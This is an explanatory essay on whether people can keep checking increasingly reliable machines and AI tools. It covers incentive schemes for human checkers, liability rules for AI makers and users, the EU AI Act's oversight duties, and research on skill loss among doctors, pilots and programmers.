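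Usage records give a partial check on what scientists say. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up on its output, for instance by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may have been saving their effort for requests where their knowledge was most useful, or ChatGPT may have made more mistakes on those requests. The records also miss any checking that scientists did elsewhere, such as in a laboratory.

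### An IT team that redesigned its leftovers

One IT operations team came closest to moving from fixing to design. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, Tom Limoncelli's article in Communications of the ACM, describes a team that looked after hundreds of physical computers and automated most of the repairs. Alerts to the person on call fell from one or two a day to usually less than one a week. Some members of the team used the time this freed to improve the repair tools, and others to improve how they tested and released software.

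They also reconsidered the tasks that the automation had left them. The most difficult was a recovery procedure that risked losing customers' data to avoid a restart. With fewer other tasks to think about, the team realised that customers minded losing data much more than waiting for a restart, so it replaced the procedure with one that was already automatic. The same people who had done the repairs chose to do the design work, which eliminated some of the remaining manual tasks. But this is one person's account of his own team's success, and it gives no figures for hours of work.

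Limoncelli thinks the design of the automation made this possible. It used the same tools as the staff, displayed what it was doing, and alerted them when it got stuck, so they kept learning about the system. He was replying to a reader whose team had automated a major process and found, a few years later, that nobody there remembered how to do it by hand or understood the automation well enough to debug it.

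Automation can also cut people off from information they need for troubleshooting. *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design* (Crowston and Bolici, 2020) gives the example of support specialists who answer computer users' questions and also monitor how well the systems are running. A change in the questions can be the first sign of a problem. If a machine answers all the questions, the specialists need another way to notice problems.

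The people who were best at the old job may not be the best at working with the machine. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, had IT support workers solve problems both by hand and with a tool that listed likely solutions. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced struggled to judge its suggestions. The most experienced were the best at spotting its errors, but they also rejected good suggestions, partly because they felt they would be held responsible for anything that went wrong.

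## Can pay or legal liability keep people checking a machine that is rarely wrong?

Even if people move into troubleshooting and design, many employers still want someone to check the machine's output and override it when it is wrong. Employers can't see how hard that person is concentrating, so an obvious solution is to pay for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that this gets more expensive as the machine improves, a problem they call the "human-AI contracting paradox".

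### Paying for correct output

Suppose a machine errs with probability p. A checker who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e), and the employer pays a bonus w for each correct output. The output is correct with probability 1 − p + p·q(e), because effort matters only when the machine is wrong. The checker therefore adds effort until

p·q′(e)·w = c′(e).

Suppose a checker who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) = e of the machine's errors, and this effort costs the checker £e²/2. If the machine errs with probability p and the checker earns a bonus of £w for each error caught, the checker chooses e = p·w. Catching half the errors takes an effort of 0.5, so the employer has to pay a bonus of £0.5/p for each one caught.

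| Machine's error rate | Bonus per correct output | Average pay per case | Errors caught per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | 0.5 |

The effort costs the checker only 12.5p per case in every row. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that would have been correct anyway. A checker who did nothing would still collect an average of £499.50 per case with the most reliable machine.

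No sensible employer would pay that much, and many would pay no bonus at all. If the machine errs with probability p, the first £1 of bonus adds p units of effort, which catch p² errors per case, but it costs the employer about £(1 − p) per case. A bonus is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error costs the employer more than £(1 − p)/p². This threshold is £90 when the machine errs 10% of the time, £9,900 at 1% and £999,000 at 0.1%. These figures assume the bonus comes on top of normal pay. Turning part of a wage the employer has to pay anyway into a bonus would cost less.

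A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways employers may respond: delay adopting the machine, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one, as in Athey and colleagues' model. The summary also recommends machines whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, all among 100 cases that people can recognise in advance. The error rate in that group is 10%, so catching half the errors costs about £475 in bonuses. It would cost nearly £50,000 if the errors could be anywhere in the 1,000 cases.

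In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find a related effect when people and AI do different parts of an investment project. Better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks, which raises the pay needed to keep the worker trying and can leave workers better off.

### Why spot checks don't solve the problem

An employer could save work by verifying a random 5% of outputs and paying the bonus only on those. But the bonus would have to be 20 times as large to have the same effect, so average pay would stay the same. A checker who does nothing would still pass nearly every spot check, because the machine is nearly always right.

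Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep effort above a given level. Employers can also use more complicated rules, such as a bonus for a very high score or for agreeing with other workers. Yin and colleagues show that the cost of these rules also grows without limit as p approaches zero, although their lower bound on that cost grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

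A more complicated rule, such as an all-or-nothing bonus, can save a lot of money. Suppose someone checks 1,000 outputs from a machine that errs 0.1% of the time, and receives £824 only if all 1,000 end up correct. The checker's best choice is an effort of 0.5 on every case. This earns the bonus 61% of the time, so average pay is about 50p per case instead of £500. But the employer has to find out whether every output was correct, and the checker has a 39% chance of being paid nothing. The saving also shrinks if the machine improves and the batch stays the same size. At an error rate of 0.01%, the employer would pay about £5 per case for the same effort.

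### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the machine give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, ρ, and pay a bonus b for each planted error that the worker corrects. For a worker who doesn't mind financial risk, effort then satisfies

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e).

This condition does not depend on the machine's own error rate. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and correcting one earns £10, effort is 0.5 and pay averages 25p per task, whether the machine errs 10% of the time or 0.1%.

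The employer needs to know the right answers to the tasks with planted errors, but doesn't need to know them for ordinary tasks or observe workers' effort. The employer also needs either control over what the machine shows the worker or a supply of tasks that the machine gets wrong. Workers must not be able to spot a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the machine's answers or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but a very reliable machine makes few of them.

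Planting errors works best when there is time to remove the ones that workers miss. An employer can remove them from a set of labelled images before using it, but not from a payment that a machine sends as soon as the checker approves it.

The only tests so far are simulations by Yin and colleagues, using data from an American post-election survey and from research on proteins. Their full method, which also decides which cases people should label, reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. These savings assume that workers adjust their effort in response to planted errors as the model predicts. Real workers might respond less, or might pay closer attention because they come across errors more often.

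Checking may not be worth paying for even when it is cheap. In the example above, the employer spends about £5 for each real error caught when the machine errs 10% of the time, but about £530 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Bonuses for correct output would cost far more, but £530 would still be too much to spend on catching an error that does little harm.

### Paying people to think for themselves

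An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues add such a payment to their model and find that it makes workers check in more situations. In the earlier example, the worker stopped checking once the machine was 93.75% reliable. If the employer covered a fifth of the cost of checking, the worker would stop at 95% instead. But employers can usually observe only time or clicks, so a worker might collect the payment by opening files without reading them.

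Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a reward for solving problems independently. They start from a simple model in which someone accepts an AI system's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one carries no penalty, and thinking takes effort worth 1.2p. Someone who would be right 80% of the time by thinking the problem through will then accept any answer from the system that is at least 60% likely to be right. A bonus of 1.5p for each problem the person solves correctly without accepting the system's answer would raise that threshold to 80%. The bonus is the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right (1.2p / 0.8).

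In the experiment, 180 Americans had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one, they saw the AI system's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the answer or sorted the photograph themselves. Sixty people worked under each payment scheme, and each could earn at most £1.80 from the task.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
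|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for choosing to solve it and being right | – | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people accepted outright, but that drop exaggerates the change in effort. Many people chose to solve the problem themselves but then gave the AI's answer. Some had probably thought about the problem and agreed, but others said they had done so to collect the bonus. Planting an error in the AI's answer would have prevented this, because copying a wrong answer would have earned nothing.

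The targeted bonus helped most on images that people usually judged better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this increase as statistically significant, but it is about a tenth of the typical variation between participants. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance.

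The targeted bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers per person in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without a bonus, so an employer who cared about the number of right answers would have done better to pay no bonus.

The AI in this experiment was often wrong, because Holstein and colleagues selected a third of the images from those on which people did better than the AI. Bonuses may work differently when the machine is almost never wrong and people have few chances to learn that thinking helps.

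### From bonuses to liability

A bonus for correct output is expensive because the employer pays it whenever the machine is right, while a fine is due only when an error gets through. If the machine errs 0.1% of the time, a £500 fine for each missed error produces the same effort of 0.5 as a £500 bonus. The checker then pays an average of 25p per case in fines, so a fee of about 38p per case covers both the fines and the effort. To keep effort at 0.5 as the machine improves, the fine has to rise, reaching £5,000 at an error rate of 0.01%, but the fee stays the same.

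Yin and colleagues exclude fines by assuming that pay can't fall below zero. That assumption is realistic for most employees, who couldn't afford a £5,000 fine for a moment's inattention. But legal liability can impose a similar penalty on a company that can afford it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies that deploy AI agents will cut spending on verification to the minimum if they pay nothing when unchecked work fails.

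Lawmakers and courts also have to decide whether the machine's user or its maker should pay for mistakes. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models this choice for a machine that advises a user who makes the final decision. In the model, the maker chooses the machine's quality and price. The user decides whether to buy it and whether to make an effort before acting on its advice, and a mistake harms someone else.

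### If the user is liable

Suppose a clinic buys an AI system that predicts whether a treatment is safe for each patient, and each wrong prediction of safety causes £2,000 of harm. If the clinic has to pay for the harm, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% saves it £100 per treated patient. If it also knows the system's true error rate, it will pay up to £100 more per treated patient for the better system, so the maker will improve the system if doing so costs less than that. Obidzinski and Oytana find that making the user pay for all the harm works well in this case, because it gives both the user and the maker the right incentives.

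It works less well if the clinic overestimates the system. For example, if the clinic thinks the improvement would cut the error rate from 4% to 2%, it will pay only £40 more. If the improvement costs £60, the maker won't carry it out, although it would prevent £100 of harm.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, add that overconfident users can lead a maker to spend too much on accuracy. For example, an improvement might cut the true error rate from 8% to 6%, while the clinic thinks it cuts the rate from 5% to 1%. The clinic would then pay £80 more for an improvement that prevents only £40 of harm, so the maker would spend £60 developing it.

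### If the maker is liable

Making the maker pay for the harm removes its reason to exploit the clinic's overconfidence. But it can also remove the clinic's reason to be careful. In the 2022 model, the user can make an effort to learn whether a risky decision would bring any benefit. In the example, a doctor could find out whether the treatment would work before giving it. This doesn't reveal whether the AI system was wrong about safety, but it avoids exposing patients to a risk for nothing. The effort is worthwhile for the user if it costs less than

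(1 − a)(1 − v)(αh − vw),

where a is the system's accuracy as the user perceives it, v is the chance that the treatment works, w is what a successful treatment is worth to the user, h is the harm and α is the share of the harm that the user pays for. The table assumes that the treatment works half the time and is then worth £200 to the clinic.

| Share of harm the clinic pays for | Most the clinic will spend on effort if it knows the error rate is 10% | If it thinks the error rate is 4% |
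|---|---|---|
| 100% | £95 | £38 |
| 50% | £45 | £18 |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

If the clinic pays for none of the harm, it can only lose money by skipping a treatment, so it makes no effort. Suppose the effort costs £30 per patient. A clinic that thinks the error rate is 4% will make the effort only if it pays for at least 80% of the harm, leaving the maker to pay for at most 20%. When the effort is worth preserving, Obidzinski and Oytana recommend giving the maker the largest share of the harm that still leads the user to make the effort.

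In the 2025 version, users choose how much effort to make, and having the maker pay for a larger share of the harm can raise or lower that effort. Users become less careful as the system gets more accurate, so a maker who pays for some of the resulting harm has a reason to hold accuracy back. If accuracy falls, users may become more careful. But users also pay for less of the harm themselves, which gives them less reason to be careful.

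### If the maker has to meet a standard

Under a negligence rule, the maker pays for harm only if its product falls below a required standard. Otherwise the user pays. If the standard for the clinic's system is a 5% error rate, a maker that kept the rate at 10% would save £60 per treated patient on the improvement but owe an average of £200 in compensation, so meeting the standard is cheaper. Once the maker meets it, the clinic pays for any harm and still has a reason to be careful. In the 2022 model, this rule generally gives the best possible result, because it gives the maker a reason to reduce errors without removing the user's liability.

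But it doesn't correct the user's overconfidence. If the clinic thinks the improved system errs only 2% of the time, it will spend at most £19 on effort, so it will skip the £30 effort even though that would be worth up to £47.50 at the true error rate. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a regulator may have to choose between a high standard, at which users stop trying, and a lower one, at which they continue.

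The regulator also has to know what standard to set. If the standard is too low, the maker does too little and an overconfident user doesn't notice. If it is too high, the maker may ignore it and accept liability, which leaves the user no reason to make an effort. Courts may find it hard to tell whether a wrong prediction came from careless development, bad data or misuse. A minimum standard also can't help when overconfident users have led the maker to spend too much on accuracy.

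No regulator can set a similar standard for the user's effort, because that effort is thinking, which a court can't observe. Correcting the user's beliefs would address the problem more directly, but a maker with no competitors has little reason to tell customers that they overrate its product. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a competitor might tell them.

### When nobody is there to check

Removing the user's liability has no downside if the user can't do anything to prevent harm. Obidzinski and Oytana find that the maker should then pay for all the harm. A fully self-driving car seems to fit this case, since its passengers can't prevent an accident.

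But *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) shows that making manufacturers pay victims may not make self-driving cars any safer. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. With no liability, each owner bears that loss. If each car's manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner, the owners recover their losses, but the manufacturers pass the cost on through a charge for each mile travelled. Each owner therefore still pays $25,000 per accident on average.

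Suppose a safety feature would reduce a car's chance of such an accident by one in a thousand. It would prevent $50 of harm on average but save the buyer only $25. If the feature costs $40, the buyer won't pay for it, so the manufacturer has no reason to include it.

Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. Each owner would bear their own $25,000 loss and, through the per-mile charge, another $25,000 for the harm to the other owner. The feature would be worth $50 to the buyer, so the buyer would want it. Owners would also consider the full cost of accidents when deciding how far to travel. A negligence rule for manufacturers could produce safe enough cars, but people would travel too much because they would bear only their own losses.

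Shavell discusses the obvious objection that victims would receive no compensation. His argument also depends on the victims owning the same kind of machine. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who doesn't own one, the compensation doesn't return to the car's owner, so ordinary liability gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to prevent the accident. The same is true when the victim is a hospital patient or a job applicant.

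### What European law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than assigning liability. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

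None of these duties applies yet in December 2026, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

These rules ensure that someone can override the machine, but they don't give that person a reason to concentrate, so even a trained overseer with a stop button may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

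Obidzinski and Oytana note that the EU revised its product liability directive in October 2024 to cover software, but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. Makers of defective software may therefore have to pay damages in more cases.

### When to drop the check

Checking can increase errors even if it costs nothing, because people sometimes override the machine when it is right. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 100,000 cases, and a checker catches half of them but wrongly overrides one in 1,000 correct outputs. The checker removes 50 errors and adds about 100, so the total rises from 100 to about 150. To reduce the total, the checker would have to wrongly override fewer than one correct output in 2,000. If the machine erred 10% of the time, the same checker would add more errors than they removed only if they wrongly overrode more than one correct output in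 18.

Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and his collaborators in which radiologists performed about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Moehring suggests letting AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and saving people's attention for harder ones, as in his fact-checking experiment with Agarwal and colleagues.

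Even a checker who never wrongly overrides the machine may cost more than the errors they prevent. If a check costs £2 and catches half the errors, it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than £40 when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, or more than £4,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. An employer could reasonably stop checking a very reliable machine that sorts customer emails but keep checking one that sets radiation doses.

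The employer will make this choice well only if it bears the cost of errors. If it pays for only a tenth of the harm, it will stop checking the more reliable machine unless an error does more than £40,000 of harm. Keeping a checker mainly to take the blame may be worse than having none. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, holding an overconfident user liable can weaken the maker's incentive to improve the machine. A checker who has stopped paying attention prevents few errors to offset this.

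The money saved by dropping the check could pay for prevention instead. On a million cases a year, checking every output of a machine with a 0.1% error rate costs £2 million and catches 500 errors. A redesign that halved the error rate would prevent the same number. If it cost less than £2 million, it would pay for itself in the first year and keep preventing errors after that.

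## Can people still catch errors unaided after a machine has long done the checking?

An employer who stops using people to check for errors may later need them to do it again, because the machine may break down or be given cases it wasn't built for. If the cameras at a tennis tournament fail, for example, the supervisor can bring in line umpires, but umpires no longer get a fortnight's practice at Wimbledon each summer.

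After a machine has long done the checking, people may catch few errors because they aren't trying or because they have lost the skill. Suppose two checkers each catch 20% of errors when they don't concentrate. When they do, the one still in practice catches 80% and the one out of practice catches 40%. While the machine works, neither may concentrate, so both would catch 20% and their employer can't tell who is still in practice. If the machine fails, a large bonus for catching errors quickly raises the first checker to 80% but the second only to 40%.

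Practice helps people keep the skills they will need later. They used to get it simply by doing routine work, but they lose it when a machine takes over that work, which is why Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade.

### How a better machine can leave a weaker backup

Suppose an employer pays £100 a month to keep someone in practice at catching errors. That person's skill saves £90 a month while the machine is working and, averaged over time, another £30 a month during breakdowns, so the practice is worth paying for. A better machine then catches most of the errors the person used to catch, and the skill saves only £10 a month while the machine is working. The total saving falls from £120 to £40 a month, so the employer stops paying for practice, even though the skill would be as useful in a breakdown as before.

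Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, build a model around this effect. They add up three sources of evidence about whether a case contains an error: a baseline b that even untrained people have, the staff's skill K, and the machine's contribution G. The share of errors detected is

Φ(√(b + K + G) − a),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and a depends on how many false alarms the organisation will accept. If it accepts them on 5% of sound cases, a is 1.645. In their example, b is 0.25.

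Raising skill (K) from 2 to 3 increases detection from 44% to 56% with no machine and from 68% to 76% with a weak machine (G = 2.25). With a very good machine (G = 16), detection rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

In the model, staff lose 15% of their skill each period. They can rebuild it by training or by doing some of the routine work themselves, but either takes effect only in the next period. The organisation knows all this, bears the full harm from missed errors, and chooses whatever costs least overall. The table shows what happens when the machine fails after working for a long time.

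| | Weakest machine | Intermediate machine | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Staff skill (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the machine works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

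These figures come from a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, and a period in the model could be a week or a year. The direction of the effect is more general than its size, which depends on how quickly skill fades and how often the machine fails.

During breakdowns, the organisation with the best machine misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest machine. It isn't being careless, because over a long run that includes breakdowns it misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0%.

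An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate machine, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the machine first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A regulator could require every organisation to be able to detect at least half of all errors during any breakdown. For an organisation that bears the full harm, the rule would not raise costs with the two weaker machines, but would raise them by about 15% with the best one. For an organisation that bears 30% of the harm, it would raise costs with all three machines.

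The organisation can also catch more errors during a breakdown if its staff flag cases more readily. If the organisation with the best machine accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the share of errors its staff catch when the machine first fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no increase in skill. However, staff then hold up four times as many sound cases.

Planning to retrain people after a breakdown doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their remaining skill each month and training takes four months to have any effect. Staff who start with exactly the skill they need will have 73% of it by the fourth month. To have enough throughout, they must start with 37% more than they need.

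### When a better machine makes skill more valuable

The result reverses if a better machine makes human skill more valuable. In Gan and Gan's formula, this can happen when the organisation accepts very few false alarms and people and the machine together still miss most errors. Evidence of an error is then rarely strong enough for anyone to act on, and evidence from people and evidence from the machine each help the other reach that point.

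For example, suppose the organisation accepts false alarms on 1% of sound cases. Without a machine, raising b + K from 0.5 to 1 increases detection from 5.3% to 9.2%, or about 4 percentage points. With a weak machine that contributes 1.5, the same improvement increases detection from 18.1% to 22.8%, or 4.7 points.

Gan and Gan show that improving the machine can increase investment in skill only if the accepted false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and people and the machine together detect fewer than half of the errors. Once the machine could detect half of them with only the baseline evidence, improving it always reduces investment in skill. The increase therefore applies to weak machines, not to the highly reliable ones that people are most likely to trust with the final decision.

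A machine could also make skill more valuable by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret, an effect the formula leaves out. If training is cheap and works as well as routine practice, staff may keep their skill whatever the machine does.

The model also assumes that people's skill prevents some errors while the machine is working. If the machine has the final say and nobody can correct it, their skill prevents errors only when the machine breaks down. In the £100 example, the skill would then be worth only £30 a month, and the employer would stop paying for practice however good the machine was. Improving the machine would reduce the skill's value further only if it also made breakdowns rarer.

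### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still decides what to do about them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

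The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. With the margin of error, the fall is between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

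Lower effort is a more likely cause than lost ability. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. To rule out an unrelated trend, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. But the same argument makes it hard to believe that AI eroded their skills so quickly. The researchers' own explanation is that relying on AI made doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it, which mostly describes lower effort.

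The doctors' workload also grew. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no record of how long they took. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

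Doctors found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had lost only their unaided ability, the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, so the patients or the workload may have changed. Luck may also have contributed, because the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls.

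In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors shifted their effort. If AI flags growths, a doctor may give less attention to scanning each image and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The study did not measure those activities, so this is only a possibility. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

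Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
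| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was too large to attribute to chance. Neither group did clearly better or worse after using AI than before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a possible fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

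Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once doctors stop using it. If the effect is temporary, lower effort explains it better than lost ability, although doctors could also have regained a lost skill by practising without AI.

But doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall at a Japanese centre where they alternated between working with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years and 4,712 patients at the centre, which had AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving. The general experience doctors gained over those three years could have offset some harm from AI, though.

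None of these studies varied doctors' incentive to look carefully, so none can separate effort from ability. Together they are weak evidence that using AI for months or a few years destroys an experienced doctor's skill.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation. Werfelman reports in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

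A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position may not notice that the automation is taking it the wrong way, so a test of hand control alone could make a pilot look readier to take over than they are. But a single round of tests on 16 pilots can't show how well they did these tasks before years of automation, or how much of any decline the automation caused.

### People who never learn to do without the machine

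Experienced doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before they relied on a machine, but beginners who use one from the start may never acquire the skill the organisation later hopes to fall back on.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

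The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The group was not clearly faster at the tasks either. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people need most to check a machine's code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own.

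Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

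That assistant answered questions in a chat window, but newer agents can edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only general code snippets. The agent's users finished the game faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. Those who pasted in the instructions and automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand least. When everyone had to add features without the agent, its users did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from better code.

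This experiment links effort to ability, because someone who accepts the machine's work without reading it saves effort but later knows less about that work. But both coding experiments lasted only an hour or two, so they show what people failed to learn in one sitting, not what they would lose over a career.

An employer may not find out who can catch errors unaided until people work without the machine. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned from it. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice site that can't stop people using AI, and checked which of them qualified for supervised contests that ban it. The results fit the idea that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

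### Rules that require practice

Some regulators don't leave practice to the employer. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for two professions.

| | Airline pilots | Nuclear reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter |
| If they fall short | They may not serve as airline pilots on that type | They must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming |

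Reactor operators also have to pass an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. These exercises matter because an operator could complete every required shift without anything going wrong. The pilots' rule has a similar gap, since three takeoffs and landings give a pilot little practice at keeping track of the aircraft's position on a long flight without a map.

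In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, a government audit found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying. The agency also had little ability to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't tell whether its advice had changed anything.

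The evidence that recent practice helps is indirect. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted how well they could fly a precise approach by hand, and did so better than total flying experience or time since flight school. But pilots who choose to fly by hand may have been better at it to begin with. The study also doesn't show that three landings in 90 days are enough.

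People can also practise away from the job. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical training, which found that deliberate practice on simulators taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. An employer could therefore let the machine do all the routine work and still keep people in practice, as long as the exercises include errors like those they would have to catch.

None of the evidence Gan and Gan review shows whether the amount of practice people get affects how well they later catch errors unaided. They propose giving a machine to different teams at randomly chosen times, randomly assigning some teams extra training, and repeatedly testing everyone without the machine on errors planted in otherwise sound cases. Such a study would have to be large. In their example, a test with 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half of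 all errors from one that catches 90%, but could not reliably detect the skill a team loses in a single period.
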